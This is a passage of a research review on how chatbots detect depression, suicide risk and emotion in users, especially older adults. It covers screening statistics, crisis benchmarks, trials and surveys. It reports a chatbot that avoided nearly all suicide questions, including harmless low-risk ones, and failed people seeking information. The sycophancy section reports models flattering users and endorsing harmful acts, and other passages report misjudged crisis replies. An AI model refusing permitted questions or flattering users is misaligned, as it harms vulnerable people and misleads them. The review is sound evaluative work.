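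In the test group, 69% of the people whom the program flagged were depressed according to the PHQ-9. A clinic should expect a much lower figure, because just over 45% of the participants scored above 10 and depression is far rarer than that among ordinary patients. Suppose a health service runs a similar test on 1,000 users, of whom 100 are depressed, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 75%:

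| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 225 | 295 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 675 | 705 |

The positive predictive value is 70 out of 295, or 24%, so about three in four alerts are false. With the figures for people aged 60 or over, the test would find 63 of the 100 and raise 119 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of 35%. The program is as accurate as it was in the study, but it raises more false alarms because there are many more healthy people among those tested.

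### Depression in social media posts

People can write about what is troubling them in online posts. In *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression*, Rutter (2026) studied 688 users of Reddit, a site for long discussions organised by topic, and 210 users of Bluesky, where posts are short. All were aged 50 to 80 and had shared their account names. Nearly three-quarters of each group had been diagnosed with depression at some point in their lives. Everyone also reported their current symptoms on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. Rutter scored the sentiment of the posts with VADER, one of the tools that did poorly on lung patients' posts.

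On Bluesky, people with a history of depression wrote slightly more negatively than people without one (a correlation of −0.16). On Reddit, a past diagnosis made no difference. Reddit users with worse current symptoms wrote slightly more negatively (−0.09), but after Rutter allowed for the number of comparisons, this could be due to chance.

Rutter also counted posts containing words and phrases that psychologists associate with distorted thinking, such as "nobody" or "everyone will believe". In earlier research on Twitter, people with depression used more of such language. On Bluesky they used less, though the difference disappeared after adjusting for age and sex, and on Reddit there was no difference.

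Even the clearest of these results, a correlation of −0.16, is of little use for detection because it accounts for less than 3% of the variation. But the test was hard. The PHQ-8 covers two weeks, while the posts could go back years, and the average diagnosis came about two decades before the study. Rutter also removed capital letters and emojis, which VADER normally uses, before the analysis. Comparing a chatbot user's messages with their symptoms from the same week would be a fairer test.

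Still, if results differ between two websites for people of about the same age, a developer has no good reason to assume that either result holds for chatbot conversations. Most participants were also in their fifties, so the study is better evidence about midlife than about old age.

### Crisis messages that do not match the danger

A crisis detector has to judge how much danger a person is in as well as detect mentions of suicide, because the topic comes up both when someone asks about suicide rates for an essay and when someone has chosen a date to end their life. The response should become more urgent as the danger rises.

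In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, designed to direct high-risk users to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York tested it on 60 medical scenarios, each under 16 conditions, such as the user playing down symptoms. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the crisis message appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves. Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

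An inverted alert is worse than an unreliable one, because a clinic that used these messages to decide whom to call first would have tended to start with the people in less danger. The researchers tested the product at one point in time, so OpenAI may have fixed the fault since.

Other models match their responses to the level of risk better, but not perfectly. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) asked several models 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated for risk, and counted how often each model answered directly. GPT-5 always answered the very-low-risk questions, answered medium-risk questions 62% of the time and high-risk questions 34% of the time, and never answered the very-high-risk ones. Its successor, GPT-5.1, answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones (79% against 69%).

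Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company where most of the researchers work, never gave a direct answer to a high-risk question. But it also answered only 5% of the very low-risk questions, so its good record on high-risk questions comes in large part from avoiding questions in general. This avoidance fails people who need an answer, such as a worried daughter who asks about the warning signs of suicide.

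Detecting a crisis also depends on how openly a person speaks. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) used more than 2,000 messages from 12 public data sets and found that several language models responded fairly reliably to explicit statements of crisis, but all of them handled indirect or ambiguous ones poorly. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test that accounts for this by giving each simulated user one of four levels of suicide risk and a low, moderate or high willingness to disclose it. A test that includes high-risk users who are reluctant to disclose can show whether a chatbot responds to risk that isn't stated explicitly.

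The largest recent test, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), measures recognising a crisis separately from acting on it. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and listed what a good reply to each should contain. Three language models then checked the replies of 25 models against these lists. The three models' judgements agreed well with clinicians' (kappa 0.73).

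| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98% | 99% |
| Avoid harmful content | 95% | 97% |
| Recognise the crisis | 83% | 93% |
| Point to suitable help | 70% | 87% |
| Calm the situation | 46% | 75% |

In 35% of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one of the steps towards help that the clinicians had asked for. Most of these replies offered some route to a human, but the omissions mean that a high detection score overstates how well a chatbot would handle a crisis. Models also scored lower on conversations with several turns (69%) than on single messages (74%), and patients usually talk to a health chatbot over several turns.

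The recognition score is less reliable than it looks. Clinicians agreed less on this criterion than on any other because some thought a reply had to name the distress, while others accepted one that only showed an understanding of it.

### Older adults and indirect wishes to die

Rein and colleagues divided their imagined users only into those under and over 18, so their results can't show how models respond to an 80-year-old. This matters because older people often express a wish to die indirectly. They might say they have had a good innings, the family would manage better without them, or they see no point in taking their heart tablets any more. These remarks can also be ordinary reflections on a long life, and a listener who thinks it natural for old people to be tired of living may never ask which is meant.

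Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for late-life depression*, tested this most directly. They wrote 90 questions as if from people aged 65 or over or from their carers, 30 each at low, moderate and high risk. The high-risk questions covered suicide risk and other dangers such as severe self-neglect, and all called for immediate emergency or psychiatric help. In July 2026 they put every question to three consumer chatbots. Two psychiatrists judged the replies without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Telling someone that a wish to die is a normal part of ageing counted as a major safety error.

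| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies, all 90 questions | 79% | 72% | 60% |
| Acceptable replies, 30 high-risk questions | 63% | 50% | 37% |
| High-risk questions where the advice was not urgent enough | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

All three chatbots did worst where mistakes could do the most harm. They also gave inconsistent advice. When the researchers asked 30 of the questions again in a new conversation, ChatGPT gave advice clinically equivalent to its first answer 90% of the time and Doubao 73%. Each patient sees only one answer, so some will get bad advice even if a chatbot's answers are good on average.

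The researchers used the chatbots' ordinary modes, without extended reasoning, and newer models may do better. But the test was too easy in one respect, because each question described the situation and asked for advice about it. In a daily conversation, someone might mention the same information in passing, without asking for advice.

*GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines messages that are risky mainly because an older person sends them. For example, a question about the highest tower nearby is normally harmless, but it may signal suicide risk if the person has just written "I am so old and life feels meaningless". When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether such messages were safe, it identified 95% of the risky ones, but when it replied to them, only 45% of its replies were safe. Rein and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap. The gap suggests that a separate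 check for risk before each reply could help, and with such a check in place, Gemini's share of safe replies rose to 89%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no such gap, and 90% of its replies were safe without the extra check. The safety filters that companies run alongside their chatbots caught only 6% to 38% of the risky messages. These figures cover everything from falls to financial scams, so they don't measure how often the filters miss suicide risk. A reply also had to mention the older person's particular vulnerability to count as safe, which is a strict standard. Language models generated most of the messages from examples the researchers wrote, so real older people may phrase things quite differently.

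A chatbot can mistake an indirect wish to die for something positive. In one of the simulated conversations in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Gemini described a user's wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions, without mentioning safety or a crisis line. The simulated user was a teenage girl, but a chatbot could make the same mistake with an 85-year-old who says "I just want some peace now." A sentiment detector probably would too, because "peace" is a positive word.

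### When almost every conversation is safe

Every conversation in Rein and colleagues' test involved suicide or self-harm, so the test can't measure how often a model falsely flags a crisis. That rate matters a great deal in ordinary use, because crises are rare. If 20 of 10,000 conversations were real crises, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, which is far better than the voice test for depression, would find 18 of them. It would also flag 2% of the other 9,980 conversations, or about 200 false alarms. Only 18 of the roughly 218 alerts, about 8%, would be real crises.

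Stamatis and colleagues used a language model to audit 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 without knowing how the model had classified them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six, along with five others in the sample, giving it a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value of 55%.

The result is impressive for such a rare problem, but six cases are too few to establish sensitivity, which could be as low as 54%. The positive predictive value also depends on how common crises are among Ash's users, who came to a mental health app. With 20 crises in 10,000 conversations, as in the example above, the same specificity would produce about 84 false alarms.

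The audit also showed why one detector is not enough. Ash has a separate classifier to detect suicide risk and self-harm, and clinicians confirmed 80 conversations in which it had missed them. In 77 of these, the chatbot itself had given the user details of a crisis service. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, though a person who had read the earlier conversation would have understood them.

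A chatbot that checks on a patient every day has many chances to be wrong about the same person. If a daily check has a specificity of 98%, a well user has a 98% chance of getting through one day without a false alarm. If each day's error is independent of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45

A detector that correctly classifies well users 98% of the time on any given day would still raise at least one false alarm for 45% of them within a month.

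However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A man who says "no point bothering the doctor" out of habit will say it again tomorrow, and a woman whose resting face the software classifies as sad will have the same face all month. The false alarms would therefore be concentrated among fewer people. Among 1,000 well users, there would be about 600 false alarms in 30 days either way. If the errors were independent, about 455 people would receive at least one. If the errors came entirely from fixed habits and features, all 600 or so would go to the same 20 people, one each per day. Real systems probably lie somewhere in between.

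Both patterns do harm, but they need different fixes. If the errors are independent, waiting for two flagged days in a row removes nearly all the false alarms. Waiting doesn't help the 20 people with daily alarms, who need a detector adjusted to what is normal for each of them.

A vendor can't promise that daily use will make up for a weak test, because someone who hides a low mood well on Monday will probably hide it on Wednesday too. A detector that finds 70% of depressed people on a single day would find 97% of them within three days if its errors were independent, but the real figure is probably lower because it tends to miss the same people each time.

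### Asking instead of inferring

Mazur and colleagues checked their voice test against the PHQ-9, which most people can answer in a few minutes. A program that can get a patient to talk about their day for a minute could ask the PHQ-9 questions instead. Because the researchers used PHQ-9 results as the correct answers, no voice test scored this way can be shown to be more accurate than the PHQ-9.

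Mazur and colleagues give 88% for both the sensitivity and the specificity of the questionnaire itself in screening for depression. Among the same 1,000 users, it would correctly identify 88 of the 100 depressed people and wrongly flag 108 others, a positive predictive value of 45%. The comparison is rough because the 88% figures are not specific to older adults and come from a different kind of check. Even so, more than half of the positive results would be wrong, so a high score is a reason for a clinician to talk with the patient, not a diagnosis.

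One argument for inferring depression is that clinicians rarely ask about it. Mazur and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 4% of visits to American outpatient clinics include depression screening. A voice test could run during a phone call without taking up a doctor's time, and the clinic could then give the questionnaire only to the people the test flags. In the example above, this would spare 705 of the 1,000 users the questions, but 30 of those 705 are depressed and would never be asked. When a chatbot asks the questions, the time saved hardly justifies missing those 30 people.

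The better argument for voice tests is that people don't always answer questions truthfully. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* raises this problem with direct questions about suicide, and someone who answers "not at all" to all nine PHQ-9 questions might still sound exhausted. But a program trained on PHQ-9 scores is poorly suited to detecting such people, because anyone who hid their depression on the questionnaire was labelled healthy in the training data. To show that a voice test finds hidden depression, researchers would have to check it against clinical interviews or later diagnoses.

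*Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* describes another approach, inferring suicide risk from what patients say about their medical history, such as painful illness, poor sleep or past self-harm. Clinicians use these risk factors too, but *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites research in which predictions based only on risk factors were barely better than chance.

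Short questionnaires can be used to check older adults for depression. The first two questions of the PHQ-9, about loss of interest and low mood, work as a first check, and the one about interest can pick up people who are depressed without feeling sad. The Geriatric Depression Scale has a 15-question version with yes-or-no answers, which suit a spoken conversation.

Some evidence suggests that a chatbot can successfully give people a depression questionnaire. *Psychometric Properties of a Chatbot Version of the PHQ-9* (Dosovitsky, Kim and Bunge, 2021) reports that all but seven of 3,902 adults, including older adults, completed the questionnaire when a chatbot offered it. Their answers to its nine questions were also highly consistent with one another (an internal consistency of 0.90). However, the participants had volunteered through Facebook to complete the questionnaire, and this consistency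 does not show that they answered honestly.

Speaking the questions aloud may change the answers. In *The Use of Voice Assistant for Psychological Assessment Elicits Empathy and Engagement*, Mancone, Diotaiuti and colleagues (2023) gave 300 students a questionnaire about empathy on paper. A week later the students answered it again, either on paper, to an interviewer or to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The questionnaire worked the same way in all three groups, but the students who spoke to Alexa showed more empathic concern. A similar shift on a depression questionnaire would move some people across the usual cut-off of 10, so developers need to check a spoken version before relying on it. The students were 31 or younger, and older adults may react differently.

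Two projects ask older people about depression at home. *The Development and Concurrent Validity of a Multi-Sensor-Based Frailty Toolkit* describes a smart speaker that starts a conversation when a sensor detects someone in the room. It asks whether this is a good time, then asks two questions from a depression scale that need only one-word answers. In *Digital Phenotyping of Geriatric Depression*, socially vulnerable older adults opened an app each morning and answered questions from the PHQ-9 aloud, and community caregivers could listen to the recordings.

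The second project left out the question about suicidal thoughts for fear of prompting them. Clinicians generally hold that asking about suicide does not put the idea into someone's head, and many patients are relieved to be asked. Rutter left out the same question for a more practical reason, because nobody was monitoring the answers as they came in. A chatbot that asks about suicide at six in the morning needs someone who can act on a "yes". Without the question, the program has to infer the most important answer, whether the user is having suicidal thoughts.

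A chatbot can also combine asking with inferring. Bruijnes, Kesteloo and Brinkman (2023), in *Reducing social diabetes distress with a conversational agent support system*, built a chatbot for people whose diabetes causes trouble with those around them. It asks for a recent example and infers from the free-text answer whether the person is getting too little support or too much, such as relatives policing every meal. It then asks whether it has understood correctly. If it hasn't, it asks for more detail, and if it is still wrong, it offers buttons listing the possible problems. Because users can catch its mistakes, the developers were able to train it with only about 50 example stories for each problem.

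In the trial, 79 people used the chatbot and 77 read the self-help text its advice came from, in three sessions over three weeks. Distress fell by 0.31 points on a six-point scale with the chatbot and did not change with the text. The trial can't show how much of the fall came from recognising the problem correctly, because the chatbot also helped people choose a strategy and later asked whether it had worked. The scale measured the distress people expected over the next four weeks rather than what they had just felt.

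Detecting depression is harder than choosing between two familiar problems, but the same design would suit it. If a patient's messages have become shorter over two weeks, the chatbot could ask whether the patient has lost interest in things, and act on the answer rather than the length of the messages. A fair trial would compare this chatbot with one that asks every patient the same question once a week.

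## Experiments and surveys on how people react to a chatbot that reads their emotions

Such a trial would show directly whether patients are better off when a chatbot reads their emotions. The existing evidence is less direct, mostly because the chatbots that respond to emotion also differ from the comparison chatbots in other ways.

### Trials of empathic chatbots

He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, pooled 32 randomised trials with 6,089 participants. In each trial, some people used a conversational program for a mental health problem, while others joined a waiting list, read self-help material or had some other treatment. The researchers compared the programs that gave emotional and empathic responses with those that did not. The effects below are in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), and higher is better.

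| Outcome | Programs with empathic responses | Programs without |
|---|---|---|
| General distress | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Depression | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Stress | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Quality of life | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Generalised anxiety | 0.34 | 0.12 |

An effect of 0.61 means that the average user improved more than about 73% of the comparison group, compared with about 60% for an effect of 0.25. All five differences are statistically significant, and He and colleagues call empathic response a critical factor in how well these programs work.

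But the trials randomly assigned people to programs without randomly varying whether the programs were empathic, so the empathic ones may have done better for some other reason. For example, programs that targeted depression had a much larger effect on it (0.61) than those that targeted something else (0.18), and effects tended to be larger when the comparison group was only waiting. The same analysis found that programs with automatic reminders reduced depression less than programs without them (0.19 against 0.43). That is weak evidence that reminders hinder recovery, and the empathy result comes from the same kind of comparison.

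Even if empathy helps, the emotion detector may contribute nothing, because a chatbot can reply warmly without one. Suppose that 80% of the people who open a depression app on a given day feel low. A chatbot that answers every first message with "That sounds hard, I'm glad you told me" will suit those people without detecting anything. The comparison by He and colleagues doesn't separate programs that detect an emotion from programs with a sympathetic script.

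Language models can also sound warm without a separate emotion detector. The business news site Quartz describes a 2023 experiment in which health professionals compared answers to patients' questions on an online forum. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, but only 4.6% of the doctors' answers. ChatGPT was given only the written question. Its answers were also about four times as long as the doctors', which may have made them seem more caring. Because the patients didn't rate the answers themselves, the experiment can't show whether any of them felt better.

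The benefits may not last. In the trials that followed people for 17 weeks or more, the effect on depression was 0.01, which is practically nothing. The participants were 36 years old on average, and the review left out people with a physical illness but no mental health problem, so it doesn't cover many of the patients who use a chatbot for heart failure or diabetes.

### A robot that smiles back

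*Artificial Emotional Intelligence in Socially Assistive Robots for Older Adults* (Abdollahi, Mahoor and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of Ryan, a companion robot with an animated face. Ten residents of a senior living facility in Colorado took part. Their average age was 77, and they had signs of depression and of mild cognitive impairment or early dementia.

The empathic version of Ryan classifies the user's face as positive, neutral or negative ten times a second and averages the last 30 results, giving the most recent ones the most weight. It combines this score equally with a sentiment score for the user's words and uses the result to choose one of three prepared replies. For instance, after a resident describes how playing cards feels, Ryan offers sympathy if the combined score is negative, remarks on how content the resident seemed if it is positive, and asks for the reason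 if it is neutral. It also smiles back when the user smiles. The plain version follows a fixed script and shows no facial expressions.

Each resident had three sessions of about 15 minutes with one version and three with the other, and half started with the plain one. The residents rated their mood from 0 to 10 before and after each session. The median rose from 7 to 9, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). But mood rose with both versions, and Abdollahi and colleagues don't report a larger rise with the empathic one. Many people would feel better after 15 minutes of friendly attention, or would say they did to be polite.

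Only one of the three main comparisons between the versions was statistically significant. Residents spoke an average of 4.11 words per answer to the empathic robot and 3.71 to the plain one (p = 0.001). Neither their facial expressions (p = 0.446) nor the sentiment of their words (p = 0.958) differed significantly. The extra 0.4 words may not reflect greater interest, because the empathic version gave different replies, some of which may have prompted longer answers. Seven of the ten residents also improved on a depression questionnaire over the three weeks, but all ten had used both versions by then, so the improvement isn't evidence that either version works better.

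The residents' comments suggest that the smile mattered more than the detection. One resident liked Ryan when she smiled but otherwise found her "kind of crummy". A robot could smile at everyone without using a camera to detect their emotions. Four of the five researchers were affiliated with the company that makes Ryan. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

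In one recorded exchange, a 91-year-old man told Ryan, "I had fun." His words scored +0.75 and his face, read by camera, scored −0.37, for a combined score of +0.19. With a neutral face he would have scored +0.38, so the facial reading halved the combined score. The developers had already given the facial software extra training on people over 50.

### More trust, but no better help

Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, ran a similar comparison in customer service. They asked 30 people, mainly friends and relatives, to imagine having a computer fault while in a particular mood, such as how they might feel after a rough day at work. Each person then sought help from one of two chatbots built on GPT-3.5. The emotion-sensitive chatbot scored each message with the word list VADER and used the score to select one of three instructions about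 tone for the model. The other chatbot was always instructed to remain stoic and stick to the problem. Participants then rated their chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Emotion-sensitive | Stoic | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust it to help with my needs | 4.14 | 3.13 | 0.007 |
| It has the knowledge to answer my questions | 4.36 | 3.44 | 0.010 |
| I would use it again | 4.36 | 3.31 | 0.011 |
| It can handle complex queries | 4.29 | 3.50 | 0.043 |
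| It was supportive and understanding | 4.21 | 3.31 | 0.053 |

Brun and colleagues count the last row among the significant differences, but its p-value is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Two-thirds of all participants said their problem was solved, with no significant difference between those who used the emotion-sensitive chatbot and those who used the other one. Negative feelings fell after a conversation with either chatbot, again with no significant difference between the groups.

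People thought the emotion-sensitive chatbot knew more, although it helped them no more than the other chatbot did. Brun and colleagues warn that users may trust such systems too much. This matters more in health care than in computer support, because a patient who trusts a chatbot more may be more willing to follow its advice, good or bad.

The comparison also has the same flaw as the Ryan pilot. The stoic chatbot lacked a detector but was also instructed to be cold, so the participants may just have preferred a friendly chatbot. A better trial would give three groups the same warm chatbot. The chatbot would receive a reading of the user's own emotion in the first group, no reading in the second, and someone else's reading in the third. If the first group did better than the second, detection would explain the difference. The gap between the second and third groups would show how much harm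 a wrong reading does.

Users' impressions are a poor substitute for such a trial, because people can feel understood by a system that reads their emotions badly. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues had 20 people aged 22 to 90 hold two conversations of about five minutes with a robot that used GPT-4. The emotions the software detected from participants' faces matched their own reports 24% of the time, and those it detected from their words matched 45% of the time. Yet participants rated the robot's understanding of their emotions at an average of 3.6 out of 5 after the first conversation and 4.0 after the second.

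The robot's conversation instructions contained a topic, a role and an emotion to evoke, but no reading of the user's current emotion. The participants' sense of being understood therefore probably came from the conversation itself. After the second conversation, in which the robot was always meant to make people happy, 12 of the 20 said they felt happy. But the study had no comparison group, and in the first conversation the robot had mostly been meant to evoke emotions such as disgust, anger and surprise, so participants may just have welcomed the change to happier topics.

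### What a misreading does

Dragut and colleagues found two kinds of error that a health chatbot could easily repeat. People concentrated when they talked to the robot, and the facial software often mistook their serious faces for anger or disgust. It labelled participants as disgusted five of the eight times they reported feeling attentive. The language model's typical error was to confuse the emotion in a story with the emotion of the person telling it. If someone described an old fright, the model could label them as frightened even if they now found the memory funny. This error could be common with older patients who like to reminisce, because they may enjoy telling stories about frightening events, such as a flood.

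When the robot's jokes seemed forced, or when it failed to adapt to a frustrated user, some people answered only "yes" or "no", said they didn't know what to say, or changed the subject. This is only a hint that badly judged replies make people disclose less, because the researchers didn't measure what the same people would have said to a robot that responded well.

*Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (2010) tested how people react when a robot misreads a user's feelings. In the experiment, 133 people answered a survey based on videos of a robot responding to a user in a good or bad situation. The robot's response matched the user's feelings, was neutral, or was wrong. People trusted the robot less when its response didn't match the user's feelings. In the bad situations, however, they rated it as more empathic when it responded as if things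 were going well.

Participants may have taken the cheerfulness as encouragement. The result is a warning for clinics that plan to monitor a chatbot by asking patients how caring it seems, because a chatbot that responds cheerfully to bad news could score well. However, the participants judged the robot from a video, and a patient who has just described a bad night might be less forgiving.

A wrong reading can also change how people think they feel. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) tested 64 people's reactions to feedback from a sensor that measures skin conductance. The researchers described the data to one group as a sign of being "stressed" and to another as a sign of being "alert and engaged", and gave a third group no interpretation. These descriptions significantly influenced how people judged their own emotions. Participants had ways to test whether the system was right, but they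 still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgement because they believed the sensor could detect something they couldn't.

SERMO and the diabetes chatbot by Bruijnes and colleagues both ask users whether the program has understood them correctly. This is one of the best safeguards against misreading, but if people tend to accept what a machine tells them about their feelings, some will confirm a wrong answer. A patient with memory problems who can't recall much of the morning may have even less reason to disagree. The chatbot should therefore ask an open question first, such as "How have you been today?", and mention its own reading only afterwards, if at all. Developers who use patients' confirmations to measure accuracy can overestimate it, because every wrong reading that a user accepts counts as a success.

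Abdollahi and colleagues introduce their work with an imagined robot called Liz. When a nursing home resident says she is fine, Liz replies, "Are you sure? But you're not smiling." In the story the resident is sad, and the remark gets her to ask for a joke. But Parkinson's disease can reduce facial expression, so a resident who has it might hear the same remark every day, however she felt.

Even a correct reading can put people off if the chatbot claims to share the feeling. According to TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental*, Ryan Raimi of the University of Texas at Dallas and colleagues showed nearly 2,000 people the same messages between a therapist and an imaginary client with depression. Those who believed the therapist was a chatbot found the messages more judgmental. In follow-up questions, people explained that a machine has never felt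 low or lonely, so its sympathy seems hollow. Although the headline refers to patients, the participants were not commenting on their own care. Raimi advises developers to remove replies such as "I know how you feel". This advice is easy to follow, because a chatbot can ask how long someone has been lonely without claiming to know what loneliness is like.

### When the chatbot agrees too much

A chatbot can also identify a feeling correctly and then make things worse by agreeing with the belief behind it. This is an example of sycophancy, the general tendency of language models to agree with users and flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how common sycophancy is in 11 models and how it affects people.

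The researchers first compared the models' answers with human ones. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more often than people did. The models were also given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about potentially harmful acts, including deception and self-harm. Overall, the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did according to the paper's summary, or 49% according to Quartz.

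Two experiments with a total of 1,604 people tested how an agreeable chatbot affects its users. In one, participants read about a conflict and imagined themselves as the person who had asked for advice. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either agreeable or more critical. On a seven-point scale, users of the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than users of the more critical one. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts (2.04 and 1.45 points). The agreeable chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the result.

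People rated the agreeable chatbot's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who relies on user ratings to improve a chatbot is therefore likely to make it more agreeable. The developer can't detect the problem from the ratings, because the users who were most misled may be among the most satisfied.

These experiments were not about patients, and neither chatbot was reacting to a detected mood. The researchers chose conflicts with fairly low stakes and measured people's intentions rather than their actions. They did not include a group without a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the critical version talking people out of their views. Newer models may also flatter users less.

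Still, the same thing could plausibly happen with depression, because depressed people often hold beliefs about themselves and others that are more negative than the facts justify. Suppose a widow writes, "My son hasn't phoned for two weeks. He's sick of me." A good detector will report sadness. The chatbot could then say that two weeks is a long time to wait for a call and ask whether anything else might explain the silence, or it could say that her hurt makes complete sense and that she deserves better from him. Both replies are warm and fit the detected emotion, but the second treats her guess about her son as a fact. If the results of Cheng and colleagues apply to her, the second reply will make her less likely to call him.

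In CBT, which takes the first approach, the therapist takes the feeling seriously but helps the patient check the thought behind it. Better emotion detection doesn't make a chatbot do this, and could make matters worse if the developer has told the chatbot to match its replies to the user's mood. The same could happen when a user says there is "no point bothering the doctor" and the chatbot detects the resignation but only sympathises with how hard it is to get an appointment.

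Developers can test for this before release by writing messages that combine a real feeling with a doubtful claim. Clinicians would then judge separately whether each reply acknowledges the feeling and whether it endorses the claim, because a single empathy score would mix up the two.

### Surveys of the public

Whether people want a chatbot to read their emotions depends heavily on the purpose. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi surveyed 300 adults who matched the US population by age, sex and race, and another 385 people from minority groups, including people with mental illness. They judged 56 scenarios covering 14 purposes and two kinds of data in both the workplace and health care. Participants' judgements were generally unfavourable. In health care, all but one purpose drew the more negative ratings, even those that served the usual goals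 of care.

The scenarios assumed consent and confidentiality, so participants were not objecting only to secret monitoring or leaks. People who trusted health care providers with sensitive information judged the scenarios differently from people who didn't. Participants from minority groups were more concerned about privacy than the general sample, but also more positive about purposes that could improve their support or access to care.

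*Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare* analyses what 395 US adults wrote in their own words. Many of their fears were the reverse of their hopes:

- They hoped for better diagnosis and treatment, but feared more errors and bias.
- They hoped that the technology would help patients disclose what they find hard to say, but feared that it would replace the patient's own account and time with a clinician.
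- They hoped that it would detect people at risk of harming themselves or others, but feared that it would flag people who were not.
- They hoped that the people involved would understand mental health better, but feared that some would misuse the results, at a cost to patients' privacy and access to care.

Roemmich and Andalibi say their earlier work on health care used open questions from the same survey, so the two sets of results should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

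In a separate survey, Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber asked nearly 600 people about emotion detection in 11 settings, from border control to children's toys. *Feeling unheard* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2025) reports that people were most comfortable with it in health care, but even there their comfort was low. They minded the detection of happiness and surprise somewhat less than that of other emotions. This is awkward for health chatbots, which detect emotions mainly to find people who are sad, frightened or in despair.

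Other polls give quite different impressions because they ask different questions. A YouGov poll found that 11% of US adults were open to using AI tools for mental health and 49% were reluctant. The most common concern, at 53%, was a lack of human understanding or emotional nuance. In Iris Telehealth's *New Survey* of 1,000 Americans, 49% would let AI monitor their mental health patterns to detect a crisis early. Iris Telehealth sells remote mental health care, so it has an interest in the result. The two findings are still compatible, since someone can dislike the idea of a chatbot as a therapist and want AI to detect a crisis.

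That acceptance came with conditions. In the Iris survey, 73% of respondents wanted humans to make all final decisions about care. About 30% feared that false alarms would lead to unnecessary interventions, according to the company's *AI Mental Health Crisis Detection*. This fear is realistic, and support for monitoring might be lower if respondents were told how many alerts would be false.

People also seem to expect too much from the technology. In a survey of 188 people that accompanied the skin conductance experiment, *On Being Told How We Feel* found strong interest in automatic tracking of stress and emotion, but many respondents expected it to measure their feelings objectively, so some of the demand may be for a device that doesn't exist. A silly result also matters more in a medical setting, where a patient may have to explain it to a doctor, than in personal stress tracking, where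 the user can ignore it.

### What older adults ask for

None of these surveys focused on older adults. In the design discussions behind *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, older participants thought a robot would need empathetic responses and facial expressions for people to share their feelings with it. They found the study robot's voice insensitive. One man wanted a robot that asked a lot of questions so that people could talk out everything they felt. These participants wanted a good listener, and a chatbot could largely meet that need by asking open questions in a pleasant voice, without detecting emotions.

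Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports that 140 people aged 60 to 89 talked with Ami Chat, a companion chatbot that speaks in short, colloquial phrases and appears as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman. Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design then measured whether participants intended to use a social chatbot in daily life. They did not measure what participants thought of emotion detection, so the study isn't evidence that older people accept it.

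Participants were more willing to use Ami Chat if they felt confident with the technology, found its responses genuine, and felt that the conversation went both ways, as with a friend. Those who saw it as more human-like were less willing. The headline goes further than this result, because the researchers compared people's impressions of the same chatbot and didn't test a human-like version against a plainer one. But the finding fits Raimi's advice that a chatbot should be responsive without claiming human experience.

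People who rated their health as poorer were more interested in using the chatbot, mainly if they were also less satisfied with life or had trouble concentrating. If actual use follows the same pattern, companion chatbots will attract many of the people whose emotions are hardest to read, since poor concentration and a loss of satisfaction can come from depression, physical illness or early dementia.

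## Deployed systems and the risks of a wrong reading for patients who live alone

Tens of thousands of older people in South Korea talk with a care doll, a smart speaker or an automated caller at home, and most participants in the field studies live alone. Most of these systems ask set questions and sort the answers into good and bad, or just record whether anyone answered, and few identify a specific emotion.

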